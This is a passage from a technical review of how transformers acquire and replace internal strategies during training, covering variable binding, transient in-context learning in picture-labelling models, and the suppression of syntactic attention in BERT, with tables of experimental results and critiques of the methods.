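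The experiment gives little evidence of reuse. The single-head patches left out programs with answers on lines 1 and 2, so they can't show whether the two routes share heads. The routes are separate through most of the network, since one reaches the colon in layer 1 and the other in layer 11. They could still share whatever converts the vector at the colon into a digit.

The experiment also does not show whether the heuristic helped the general circuit form. The heuristic came first and remained afterwards, but the circuit might have formed as soon or sooner without it. A generator that placed the answer on each line equally often would remove the advantage of the early lines, but it would also change the mix of chains the model learns from.

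### Does a surface pattern delay variable binding?

*Variable binding* means linking a variable to its value. Zhao and Du (2026) argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that frequent surface patterns delay it. In their account, a head that attends strongly to punctuation gives very little weight to the token that defines the variable. The learning signal for attending to a token is proportional to the weight it already has. If a punctuation mark scores 5 points higher than the defining token, the defining token gets less than 1% of the attention and a correspondingly weak signal.

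They tested this in a small transformer trained on synthetic code. The model learned to bind variables sooner when they blocked the training signal from syntax tokens such as `=` and `;`. Removing these tokens from the data also shortened the plateau, and adding noise to the signal from variable tokens lengthened it. Blocking the signal is better evidence of competition than removing the tokens, because it leaves the text unchanged, while removal also brings variables closer together.

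The result doesn't transfer directly to the line heuristics. Syntax tokens are common and easy to predict, but attending to them doesn't answer the task, whereas the line-1 heuristic gives many right answers. The proposed competition is also within one head's attention weights. In Wu and colleagues' model, the short route and the chain-tracing route write to the colon in different layers, so they would have to compete mainly through the loss. Improving one route lowers the loss less on programs that the other already solves.

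### A case of reuse: variables combined with addition

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to add numbers modulo 59. Some inputs give both numbers directly, and others use variables, as in `b = 17`, `b + 19`, where the answer is 36. The model first learned to add plain numbers, then to look up variables.

In the finished model, the first layer stores the name `b` at the position of 17 and copies the terms of the sum, `b` and 19, to the position of the final equals sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the 17, because the name stored there matches the `b` in the sum, and to the 19. An MLP then adds the two numbers. The researchers could see this name matching in the weights, which supports the view, suggested by the subspace swaps, that the larger model also does a lookup.

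The same MLP does the addition whether the numbers are written directly in the sum or come from variables. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this MLP and gave it every possible pair of numbers, it added 99.94% of them correctly. The variable circuit formed abruptly between steps 5,300 and 5,400. In that interval, the equals sign went from attending only to plain numbers in the sum to attending to both terms, and accuracy on programs with variables rose sharply.

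This is a clear example of reuse, but the old mechanism correctly solved one part of the task rather than acting as a crude heuristic, and the new circuit only had to supply its inputs. The line-1 heuristic gives a finished answer, which leaves a chain-tracing circuit little to build on. A new circuit may be more likely to reuse an old mechanism that performs a necessary step than one that bypasses the computation, but two models are too few to establish this.

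The internal analysis again covers a single run. A second run had similar jumps in accuracy at different times. In the first run, the model was slow to handle the variable `b` as the second term of a sum, a placement that the training data excluded. In the second run, it was slow to handle `k` as the first term.

### A takeover after accuracy has levelled off

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) used a simpler task in which the model continues a pattern. After "cat dog dog, sun moon", the answer is "moon", because the example repeats its second word. After "cat dog cat, sun moon", the answer is "sun". The researchers replaced the average internal vector for one pattern with that for the other, leaving all the tokens unchanged, and measured how often this switched the answer, which they call the *flip rate*.

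With a vocabulary of 500 tokens or more, accuracy and the flip rate rose together. With 100 tokens, the flip rate was only 5% when accuracy reached its 95% threshold, and it rose sharply only after much more training. With 50 tokens, a 12-layer model started from a flip rate of 0% and took about 6.5 times as long to develop the abstract representation as to solve the task. A two-layer model's accuracy took longer to converge, but its flip rate was already 96.2% when it did.

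Unlike in the program task, the accuracy curve showed no sign of this later change. Li and Webb think that the larger model first used token statistics and that the smaller one lacked the capacity to do so. However, they didn't trace the early solution. The generator in this experiment also drew tokens at random, so a token's identity carried no information about the pattern. A low flip rate shows that the model wasn't using the abstract representation they tested for, but not what it used instead.

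More varied data made the change happen earlier. With 100 tokens and ten patterns instead of two, the flip rate was 95% when accuracy converged. Training data can therefore affect whether a model passes through an early solution, as the number of classes did in Minegishi and colleagues' task.

### Several ways of binding in pretrained models

Pretrained language models also combine position with content. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes two mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues identified in 2025. If a text lists several foods and the box each one is in, a model can find the jam's box by looking for the word "jam". It can also use the jam's position, retrieving the second box because the jam came second in the list.

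In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), the positional account described the behaviour of Google's Gemma-2-2B well for the first and last groups of items in a list, but much less well for those in the middle. A positional rule and a content-based rule coexist here too, but these studies examined finished models, so they can't show which rule came first or whether one took over from the other.

*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* reports that pretrained models follow chains of references only a short way by default, and that a small trained edit, with the original weights frozen, lets them continue further from one reference to the next. The edit was trained on the task, so the result doesn't show that the complete longer mechanism existed beforehand. It does suggest that a model whose outputs still reflect the shorter computation may need only a small change in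 its weights to trace longer chains.

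## Temporary in-context learning: one circuit shared by two strategies

In most of the cases so far, a transformer moved from a crude rule to a more general computation, but the order can also be reversed. In the picture-labelling task of Chan and colleagues, a model first learns to read labels from the context, so it can label even characters it has never seen. After much longer training, it comes to rely on labels stored in its weights and loses the earlier skill.

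### A skill that appears and then fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer models on inputs with eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight pictures showed the same character as the ninth, and each character kept its label throughout training. The models could therefore either copy the label from the context or recall it from training.

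To test in-context learning, the researchers gave the characters new labels, 0 and 1, chosen at random for each input. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had seen no decline on this kind of data because they stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. The later runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

| Change to the model or data | Effect on in-context learning |
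|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider residual stream | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More classes of character | Higher peak, slower decline |
| 20 pictures per class instead of 10 | Higher peak, faster decline |
| Some classes moderately more common | Later peak, slower decline |
| Some classes extremely common | It never appears |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | No decline within the run |

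Singh and colleagues suspected that two circuits were competing for space in the residual stream. To test whether a wider stream simply makes in-context learning easier, they also trained models on data that allowed only one of the two strategies. Width consistently helped recall from the weights but not in-context learning, so reduced competition is the more likely reason that in-context learning declined more slowly in wider models.

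Results with the penalty on large weights support the same conclusion. The penalty preserved in-context learning when applied only to the MLPs or only to the network that encodes the pictures, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Earlier research had located stored facts mainly in MLPs, so the penalty probably works by discouraging such storage. A similar penalty helped the general solution displace memorised answers in the modular-addition network, whereas here it stops memorised answers from displacing a general solution that has already formed.

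Other researchers have seen the same rise and fall. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) reports it in a simpler model whose weights could be read. At the peak, the weights resembled a known algorithm for learning from examples, but by the end of training they no longer did. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that the decline depends on how a model gets its depth. A looped model, which ran the same four layers three times, kept more of its in-context learning than an ordinary 12-layer model. So did a model that started with four layers and grew to 12 by duplicating them. The looped model was also much worse at recalling stored labels.

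An appendix to the 2023 paper reports that the models labelled a character better when its usual label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong character. This suggests that the strategy that replaces in-context learning still uses the context, along with what is stored in the weights.

### A smaller model and four tests

To find the circuits, Singh and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs. They rotated and flipped the original characters to get 12,800 classes, with 20 pictures each. Every input had two labelled pictures and a query picture, and one of the labelled pictures always showed the same character as the query.

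Four tests distinguish the possible strategies. Suppose that in training the character P always has the label 7, Q has 12 and R has 30, and that the query is a picture of P:

| Input | Context | Answer | Strategy that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | P 7, Q 12 | 7 | Any |
| New labels | P 0, Q 1 | 0 | Copy the label next to the matching character |
| Label absent | Q 12, R 30 | 7 | Recall from the weights alone |
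| Label misplaced | Q 7, R 30 | 7 | Recall, or choose the familiar label from those in the context |
| Flip | P 12, Q 7 | 12 or 7 | 12 by reading the context, 7 by using the stored label |

The test with a misplaced label revealed the final strategy. A model that recalls P's label without help should pass both this test and the one with the label absent, but these models passed only the misplaced-label test. They combined stored knowledge with the context, which Singh and colleagues call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The stored knowledge connects P with 7, and the context limits the choice to two labels.

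Even after 16 times the usual training, accuracy was only 0.08% when the correct label was missing from the context, compared with 0.008% for random guessing among the 12,800 labels. Training does little to improve this accuracy because the correct label is always in the context of the training examples, and the model only has to distinguish it from one other label.

The score on the flip test rose towards 100% as in-context learning formed, then fell back through 50%, the crossing defined earlier as the takeover, and ended at 0%. From about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences, the model showed both abilities on the other tests, so the 50% score in this period reflects a balance between them rather than guessing.

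### Choosing a label that is already in the context

In the finished model, the second-layer heads attend from the query picture to its label, whichever character that label stands next to, and copy the label to the output. This pattern is called a *skip-trigram* because it links three tokens that need not be adjacent. For example, if the label for P is 7, and 7 appeared earlier, the model predicts 7 when the current token is a picture of P.

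One layer is enough to implement this rule, but the two-layer model also used its first layer. The ablations described earlier showed that the second layer relied heavily on the first for its keys and values, which come from the label positions, and very little for its query, which comes from the final picture. The first layer must therefore process the labels in a way that the second layer needs.

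An induction circuit has the same dependence, so Singh and colleagues asked whether the new strategy reused part of the old one.

The model must store 12,800 associations in eight small heads, and it seems to spread each association over several of them. On average, each head gave about 80% of its attention to the right label, but the heads differed considerably on individual inputs. Sharpening one head's attention improved the answers when the other seven were switched off, but often made them worse when all eight were active. Singh and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence that the heads work in *superposition*, jointly storing many overlapping associations, so that their effects don't simply add up.

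### The first layer changes and the second stays

The transplants between checkpoints, described earlier, traced the takeover to the first layer. In one set of hybrids, Singh and colleagues replaced every checkpoint's second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. Apart from the initial plateau, the hybrids reproduced the whole course of training, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. A second layer from a model that no longer learned in context could still support in-context learning when joined to an earlier first layer.

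In the opposite hybrids, the first layer and the picture embedding stayed fixed at one checkpoint while the second layer changed as it had in the original run. Their behaviour stayed almost constant from that checkpoint on.

The attention maps indicate that some first-layer heads at the label positions attended to the preceding picture during the period of in-context learning, and later to the label itself. In the main run, heads 1, 4 and 7 showed the earlier pattern, and removing them from checkpoints between about 3 million and 15 million sequences reduced in-context learning to chance.

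On flip inputs, the second-layer heads also switched their attention from the label given in the context to the label learned in training. Without the transplants, a researcher could easily have concluded that these heads had been retrained. Edelman and colleagues had warned that a change in the first layer can alter the second layer's attention map in this way.

The model reuses the second layer, while self-attention replaces previous-token attention in the first. Gibson and colleagues found the reverse when their Markov-chain models switched from inference to memorised chains. The first layer kept reading the preceding state, and the second layer changed. Which layer is reused evidently depends on what the two strategies have in common.

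### How the same second layer gives two answers

The second layer can serve both strategies if it always compares the query picture with whatever the first layer has written at each label, then copies the label with the best match. When first-layer heads attend to the preceding picture, they write that picture at the label's position. Singh and colleagues believe that when these heads attend to the label itself, they write a stored, typical picture of the character the label belongs to. The researchers couldn't verify this directly, but it would explain why the second layer doesn't need to change.

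A small calculation shows how a gradual shift between the two could work. Suppose the first layer writes a mixture at each label, with a share w from the preceding picture and 1 − w from the stored one. Let two different drawings of the same character have a similarity of 0.7, and let drawings of different characters have a similarity of 0. If the stored picture is the average of 20 such drawings, each drawing matches it at about 0.85, because averaging removes much of the variation. The second layer then gives these scores:

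| | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training input: right label | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Training input: other label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip input: label given in the context | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Flip input: label learned in training | 0 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

On training inputs, the correct label scores highest for every value of w, so accuracy stays the same during the shift. Its margin still grows as w falls, so training applies a small but constant push towards the stored picture. On flip inputs, the answer changes when w drops below about 0.55. A real model has eight first-layer heads and may mix them in more complicated ways, but the example shows that a model can change strategy completely without a sudden event or a temporary loss of accuracy.

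It also agrees with Singh and colleagues' explanation for the final preference. In-context learning has to match the query to a drawing that varies between inputs, while the rival strategy matches it to something fixed.

### The later strategy helps the earlier one to form

Singh and colleagues looked to the shared second layer to explain why in-context learning appears at all if stored labels work better in the end. They trained a new model on data where labels were reassigned for every input, so the model could succeed only by using the context. Its loss stayed for a long time at the level expected from guessing between the two labels. In-context learning had formed quickly on the ordinary data, so it was easier to learn when the model could also solve the task with stored labels.

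Next they repeated the training on reassigned labels, but fixed the second layer and output weights at their values from the end of an ordinary run. The model then had only the first layer left to learn, and in-context learning formed rapidly. This fits a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues, which attributed such plateaus to several parts of a circuit having to develop at once.

There was an obvious objection. The ordinary run had gone through a period of in-context learning, which might have shaped its second layer. So the researchers trained another model only on inputs with misplaced labels, where matching the query to a picture in the context is impossible. They took second layers from various points in that run and again trained the rest of the network on reassigned labels:

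| Source of the fixed second layer | Does in-context learning form? |
|---|---|
| Before about 10 million sequences | No |
| About 10 to 32 million sequences | Yes |
| After about 32 million sequences | No |

A second layer that has never taken part in in-context learning can therefore support it, but only within a limited window. Before the window, the layer presumably can't yet match pictures and copy labels well enough. Afterwards, it has probably become too specialised in using stored labels. The second layer taken from the end of the ordinary run could still support in-context learning, although that model also relied on stored labels by then. Its earlier period of in-context learning may have kept it compatible with both strategies.

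These experiments show that the second layer of the rival strategy is enough to end the plateau. They are less direct evidence about ordinary training, where both layers develop together and in-context learning itself may be responsible for much of the second layer's formation. Comparing the ordinary data with the reassigned labels suggests that the rival strategy helps in ordinary training too, but the first layer also has different things to learn from the two kinds of data.

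The early strategy, in-context learning, seems neither necessary for the later one nor much of an obstacle to it. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the preceding token throughout training, in-context learning never formed, but the use of stored labels developed on nearly its usual schedule. This evidence is clearer than that from the other cases because the researchers blocked the early mechanism itself and left the data unchanged.

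They also considered whether in-context learning appears only because some heads happen to start close to the right weights. They retrained the model from the same initial weights with heads 1, 4 and 7 of the first layer switched off, and other heads took over. In-context learning formed slightly later and faded more slowly.

Whether in-context learning appears also depends on timing. When some of the checkpoints trained only on misplaced labels were then trained on the ordinary data, the early ones went through a temporary period of in-context learning, but the later ones, which had already learned to use stored labels well, never did. Singh and colleagues use the business term *coopetition* for this mixture of cooperation and competition.

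### A toy loss with shared and competing parts

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a loss function with four learnable vectors. The vectors a and d stand for the two possible first layers, in-context learning and stored labels respectively, and both strategies share b and c, which stand for the second layer. If each vector is simplified to a single number with a target of 1, the loss is

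L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α a²d²

The expression (1 − abc)² is the error of in-context learning, and (1 − dbc)² is the error of the strategy that uses stored labels. Because the two are multiplied, reducing either one lowers the loss. The constant μ prevents in-context learning from bringing the loss all the way to zero, and α sets the cost of having both first layers at once. With μ = α = 0.1, as in the published simulation, the main states have these losses:

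| State | a | d | b and c | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Both strategies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Stored labels only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model can move from in-context learning to stored labels while its loss keeps falling. Starting from a = 1 and d = 0, raising d to 0.5 lowers the loss from 0.1 to 0.05. Reducing a then lowers the loss further because of the term with α, and as a shrinks, d can keep growing.

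The two strategies cooperate because they share a part. While a is still small, the learning signal it gets from its own error is proportional to bc. Raising both b and c from 0.1 to 0.9 increases that product from 0.01 to 0.81, so a gets 81 times as much signal. Anything that trains b and c, including the rival strategy, therefore speeds up in-context learning.

Timing matters because the errors are multiplied. The signal for a is also multiplied by (1 − dbc)². Once stored labels work well and dbc has reached 0.9, this factor is 0.01, which leaves almost no signal for in-context learning to form. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) derives a similar effect for a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. Once that model has stored an association, the learning signal for in-context learning disappears on the inputs that the association already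 handles.

The remaining factor is learning speed. In the full version, a, b and c have 20 entries each and d has 160. Longer vectors take longer to learn, so in-context learning gets ahead and d catches up later. In the simulation, the error of in-context learning fell and then rose again, but in some of the 12 runs the vectors never left the initial plateau.

Reproducing the rise and fall is only modest support for the account, since the researchers chose the terms to include sharing, competition and a difference in speed. An effect they hadn't planned is more persuasive. In the simulation, the strategy that uses stored labels briefly got slightly worse as in-context learning finished forming. Singh and colleagues then rechecked the transformer's loss curves and found the same setback. They suspect that competition causes it but don't fully understand why.

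### Making in-context learning last

With μ = 0 in the toy loss, in-context learning can reach a loss of zero, and because it forms faster, it stays. This led to the prediction that in-context learning would also persist in the transformer if nothing made reading the context slightly worse than using stored labels. If that disadvantage comes from having to match two different drawings, it should disappear when the context contains exactly the same picture as the query.

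Singh and colleagues trained models on such inputs. Each class still had 20 pictures, so storing its label was as hard as before. In-context learning formed and persisted, and the flip-test score rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. In the earlier example, a preceding picture identical to the query would have a similarity of 1, compared with 0.85 for the stored average, so training would favour w = 1.

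The result also held in a 12-layer model with MLPs. Each training input had eight labelled pictures, and the three showing the query's character were identical to the query. Over about 400 million sequences, the model's flip score showed no sign of falling. The ordinary 12-layer model's score had started to fall by then, but that model hadn't completely lost the skill, so the comparison covers only part of the decline.

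The models that keep in-context learning may not have learned quite the same skill. A model that always sees identical pictures could learn to match images instead of characters, and the flip score alone can't rule this out. But copying just any label from the context would not work, because the context also contains a different character with another label. *Contrast Matters* (2026) finds that when language models are fine-tuned with examples in their context, this kind of contrast determines whether they learn in-context learning or indiscriminate copying.

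### How general the result is

Different random seeds changed the timing in the two-layer model but not the sequence of events. The architecture and data mattered more. In-context learning formed when the model learned its own vectors for token positions, but not with two standard alternatives. Singh and colleagues think that small models have trouble developing previous-token heads with those alternatives. With 1,600 classes instead of 12,800, in-context learning appeared briefly but never became dominant. When each of the 1,600 classes also had only five pictures, it never appeared.

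Adding MLPs to the two-layer model had little effect in the main setting. But with 12,800 classes and five pictures per class, in-context learning faded and later returned, so it is unclear which strategy such a model would end up using. The researchers therefore restricted the circuit analysis to models without MLPs. In larger models, they tested the prediction about identical pictures but not the claim that the two strategies share a second layer.

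*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* explains the fading without referring to particular circuits. In this account, a model's preference for a strategy depends on how well the strategy fits the data and how complex it is. In-context learning would then come first because one rule covers every character, and stored labels would replace it once the model had seen enough data to justify thousands of separate associations. This account is consistent with the 2023 finding that a penalty on large weights preserves in-context learning.

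*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead treats the early skill as underfitting. On this view, the model is learning the memorising solution from the start, and a rough version of that solution happens to resemble the general one. This may be true for the tasks the paper studies, but it fits the two-layer transformer less well, because blocking previous-token attention in that model removed in-context learning while the memorising strategy still developed almost as usual.

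## Grammar in BERT: suppressing an attention pattern during training

Singh and colleagues stopped in-context learning from forming by blocking one kind of attention throughout training. Chen and colleagues partly suppressed attention between grammatically related words in BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, to find out whether the model has to develop this attention before it can learn grammar.

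### Masked words and grammatical neighbours

Training hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and BERT predicts them from the words on both sides. Chen and colleagues trained a 12-layer version on 512-token passages from English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

Filling many of the gaps requires grammar as well as topic. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the missing word could be "are" but not "is", because it has to agree with "keys". Linguists record such links in a *dependency parse*, which connects every word except the main one to a single parent. In "The bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". Some heads in a trained BERT each specialise in one type of link, such as adjective to noun or object to verb. Chen and colleagues call this tendency *syntactic attention structure*.

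They measure it by using each head to predict a word's parent. The prediction is the other word with the largest attention weight to or from the given word. The *unlabeled attachment score* (UAS) is the share of correct predictions over all links, counting only the best head for each type of link. Suppose a text has 60 links from adjectives to nouns and 40 from objects to verbs. If the best adjective head predicts 48 correctly and the best object head predicts 20, UAS is 68/100, or 68%. The score is generous because the researchers choose the head according to the type of link, which a real parser would have to work out itself.

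The researchers measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other has an error, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". To score a sentence, they hid each word in turn and added up the log-probabilities the model gave to the hidden words. The model gets the pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing gives 50%. They also used GLUE, a benchmark that covers a range of language-understanding tasks, and trained each model briefly on a task before testing it.

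### Attention first, grammar second

In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply at about 20,000 to 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of the drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy turned sharply upward a little later. All three random seeds showed this order when the turning points were dated with the break formula described earlier. Both scores also rose early in training in the MultiBERTs, a public set of 25 separately trained copies of BERT, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show which rose first.

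GLUE scores rose together with UAS, before the second jump, and accuracy on some of the BLiMP sets fell when the attention pattern appeared. The complexity of the model's internal vectors, estimated by how many dimensions they occupy, declined for most of training but rose between the two jumps. Chen and colleagues interpret that interval as a period of rapid memorisation.

A consistent order is suggestive, but some third change could have caused both jumps. The missing correlation across seeds, which led the researchers to intervene during training, comes from the finished MultiBERTs, where a higher UAS did not go with a higher BLiMP score. (The published R² values for this comparison are far below zero, which a least-squares line fitted to the same points can't produce, so the scatter plots are better evidence than the numbers.)

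### Penalising and rewarding the pattern

The penalty or reward is an extra term in the loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting the masked words, and the sum runs over every pair of a word and its parent. The score γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head, plus the largest from j to i in any head. If the strongest weight from "nests" to "ugly" is 0.6 and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, γ is 0.9. A positive λ penalizes attention between a word and its parent, and a negative λ rewards it. For suppression, the researchers used λ = 0.001.

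Because γ takes the largest weight over all heads, moving the pattern to a different head doesn't avoid the penalty. Spreading it over many heads might, since each weight would be small but the combined information could still be useful.

The results are averages over three seeds:

| | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
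| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

With the pattern suppressed throughout training, neither UAS nor BLiMP had a clear jump. Two results in the table suggest that the penalty hurt grammar more than the model's other abilities, rather than just making the model worse overall. At 100,000 steps, the rewarded model had a much higher loss than the suppressed one, but its BLiMP score matched the ordinary model's. And after 300,000 steps, the suppressed model had nearly the same loss and GLUE score as the ordinary model at 100,000, but its BLiMP score was 0.62 instead of 0.74. The size of that gap is uncertain, because the 0.62 has a standard error of 0.05.

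At 100,000 steps, the suppressed model scored 17 points above chance and the ordinary model 24, so the suppressed model had about 70% of the ordinary gain. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong if they mean all grammatical ability. Some pairs are probably easy to judge from common word sequences alone. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review, also points out that BLiMP is an incomplete test of grammar, even for English.

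Rewarding the pattern did not raise BLiMP scores clearly above the ordinary level either. In the rewarded models, grammatical ability jumped before UAS had levelled off, which suggests that the pattern only has to reach a certain strength. This could explain why UAS and grammatical ability did not correlate across the 25 MultiBERTs. If all of them had passed that threshold, their remaining differences in UAS would not affect grammar.

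### What the suppressed model learned instead

The suppressed model's loss dropped suddenly at about 6,000 steps, well before the drop in ordinary training, and the model was briefly ahead of both the ordinary and the rewarded models. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for an *alternative strategy* that doesn't depend on syntactic attention.

The researchers cut segments of different lengths from documents, hid one token in each, and tracked how well each model predicted it during training. The suppressed model improved first on the longest segments and then on progressively shorter ones. The ordinary model seemed to improve on all lengths at once, although its checkpoints from that period may be too sparse to show a sequence. The suppressed model's attention also depended less on the distance between tokens. The researchers infer that it was using the general content of a passage. For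 example, mentions of a pianist and a concert make "piano" a likely word wherever they occur in the passage, but such clues help much less in choosing between "is" and "are".

The paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether the suppressed model's attention was more or less concentrated. The model's preference for long contexts may also have a simpler explanation than syntactic attention normally crowding out a long-range strategy. Grammatically linked words usually stand close together, so the penalty discourages attention to many nearby words but leaves attention to distant ones mostly unpenalized. A control with an equal penalty on attention to nearby but unrelated words would help to decide between the two explanations.

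### Which strategy is the simple one?

Chen and colleagues regard syntactic attention as a simple strategy that the model adopts early and that then hinders richer ones. On this view, it corresponds to the crude rule in the program task (copying the first number) rather than to the circuit of attention heads that solved the task properly. The general tendency of networks to learn simple functions early is called *simplicity bias*.

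They offer several reasons. The complexity of the model's vectors fell steeply just before the pattern appeared. Suppressing the pattern let the alternative strategy emerge sooner. Rewarding it lowered the loss early in training but made the model perform worse later. They also argue that a pattern that people can interpret must be simple.

This last argument is weak. Researchers could also interpret the modular-addition circuit, which displaced memorised answers late in training. The result from the rewarded model is ambiguous too. The reward continued for the whole run and rewarded the model for attending to grammatical neighbours even where this was useless. That would raise the final loss whether or not the pattern is a simple strategy in ordinary training.

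The earlier appearance of the alternative is the best evidence for competition, but the timing is puzzling. The alternative appeared at about 6,000 steps under suppression, while the attention pattern didn't jump until about 20,000 steps in ordinary training. If the pattern delays the alternative, it must affect training long before it is detectable in UAS. The alternative is also the simpler of the two if "simple" means "quick to learn".

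The two roles are compatible, though. The model could need syntactic attention to make verbs agree with their subjects, even if that attention also takes up heads that would otherwise learn to use distant context. The experiment did not identify an earlier grammatical heuristic that the pattern took over from. Nobody traced what the ordinary model was doing in its first 20,000 steps, or built inputs on which syntactic attention and the long-range strategy would give different answers.

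### When the penalty ends

If syntactic attention keeps BERT from learning something better, suppressing it for a while at the start of training should help. The researchers suppressed it with λ = 0.001, then set λ to 0 at a chosen step.

| Penalty ends | Syntactic attention afterwards | Model at 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Well before the alternative strategy appears | Jumps sooner and higher than usual | As good as the ordinary model or slightly better |
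| While the alternative strategy is emerging, around step 6,000 | Weaker and later | Worst loss, GLUE and BLiMP |
| Long after | No clear jump | Limited damage |

Ending the penalty at step 3,000 gave a loss of 1.75 instead of 1.77. The difference is statistically significant, but the gains on GLUE and BLiMP are not, and by 300,000 steps both models had a loss of 1.55. Chen and colleagues picked the 3,000-step model out of several because it had the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, which tends to exaggerate its advantage because the results are noisy. So a short suppression does no harm and may speed up training a little, but these results are poor evidence that syntactic attention does lasting damage to ordinary models.

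Ending the penalty mid-transition harmed performance on every type of BLiMP test except ellipsis. The harm remained when the researchers compared all the models 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so a shorter time without the penalty can't be the cause. They think that a network is fragile during a sudden change, and that a bad optimiser step then can have permanent effects. Another possibility, consistent with their idea of competition, is that the half-formed alternative already worked well enough to weaken the training signal for syntactic attention, but not well enough to replace it.

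The learning rate complicates both explanations. It rose over the first 10,000 steps, so models released from suppression at 3,000 and 6,000 steps differed in learning rate as well as in what they had learned. Repeating the experiment with a shorter or longer warm-up would show whether the damage depends on the transition or on the step number.

A long suppression seems to prevent syntactic attention from developing afterwards, at least within the period tested. Similarly, the picture-labelling models that had already learned to use stored labels well never developed in-context learning. Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether to call this a *critical learning period*, a time when a network must learn something or never learn it properly. At one point they suggest that the 6,000-step transition ends such a period. Elsewhere they reject the term because the models acquire the pattern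 as soon as the penalty stops, which is true only of the models released early.

### Side effects of the penalty

The experiment can't rule out that the penalty also suppressed some other mechanism, and that grammar depends on that one instead. Chen and colleagues reply that when they ended the penalty at different times, the jump in attention moved and the jump in grammar still followed it. This is stronger evidence of a link than the order of the two jumps in ordinary runs. But ending the penalty releases everything it suppressed, so a related mechanism would have shifted by the same amount. The researchers partly accept this, and claim only that the cause is syntactic attention or something strongly associated with it.

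Researchers can also remove what makes a mechanism useful without penalizing its attention weights. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does this for induction heads by masking the loss so that copying an earlier continuation never gives the right next token, but this changes what the model learns from. With either method, three seeds per setting are enough to establish a difference in loss as large as 2.39 against 1.77, but not one of 0.02.

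### Tests on other models

The most direct follow-up, Aoyama and Wilcox's *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), applied a similar penalty to two-layer GPT-2 models, which predict each word from only the words before it. With λ = 0.001, UAS rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With λ = 0.01, it hardly rose at all. BLiMP scores were highest with no penalty and fell as the penalty increased. The effect of suppressing the pattern throughout training therefore isn't limited to BERT. Aoyama and Wilcox never lifted the penalty partway through training, so the claims about brief suppression and the fragile transition still depend on the BERT experiments.

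They also found the same order of events in three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. UAS jumped at around 512 million tokens, and BLiMP rose immediately afterwards. The order was less clear in the small GPT-2 models, because BLiMP had already climbed a good deal before UAS jumped, then paused, then climbed again.

They mainly studied how well a model's word probabilities predict the time people spend reading each word. This fit improves early in training and then usually gets worse, at about the time specialised heads form. Suppressing syntactic attention during training tended to improve the final fit. When they ablated single heads at checkpoints around this transition, some heads strongly affected the fit, but no correlation between a head's specialisation (in grammatical links or in induction) and the effect of removing it remained significant after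 correction for multiple tests. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore suspect that the fit gets worse because the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, not because of the specialised heads themselves.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found a similar lack of correlation in a larger set of models. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, they trained small classifiers to recover dependency parses from the internal vectors of 32 language models. How well a parse could be recovered did not predict a model's overall BLiMP accuracy. On individual BLiMP sentence pairs, the classifier's success at finding the relevant link, such as subject to verb, matched the model's success on the pair only 40–60% of the time. The classifiers read the residual stream rather than the attention weights, so they measure syntax differently, but the result is further reason not to assume that a model uses syntactic information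 just because it is present.

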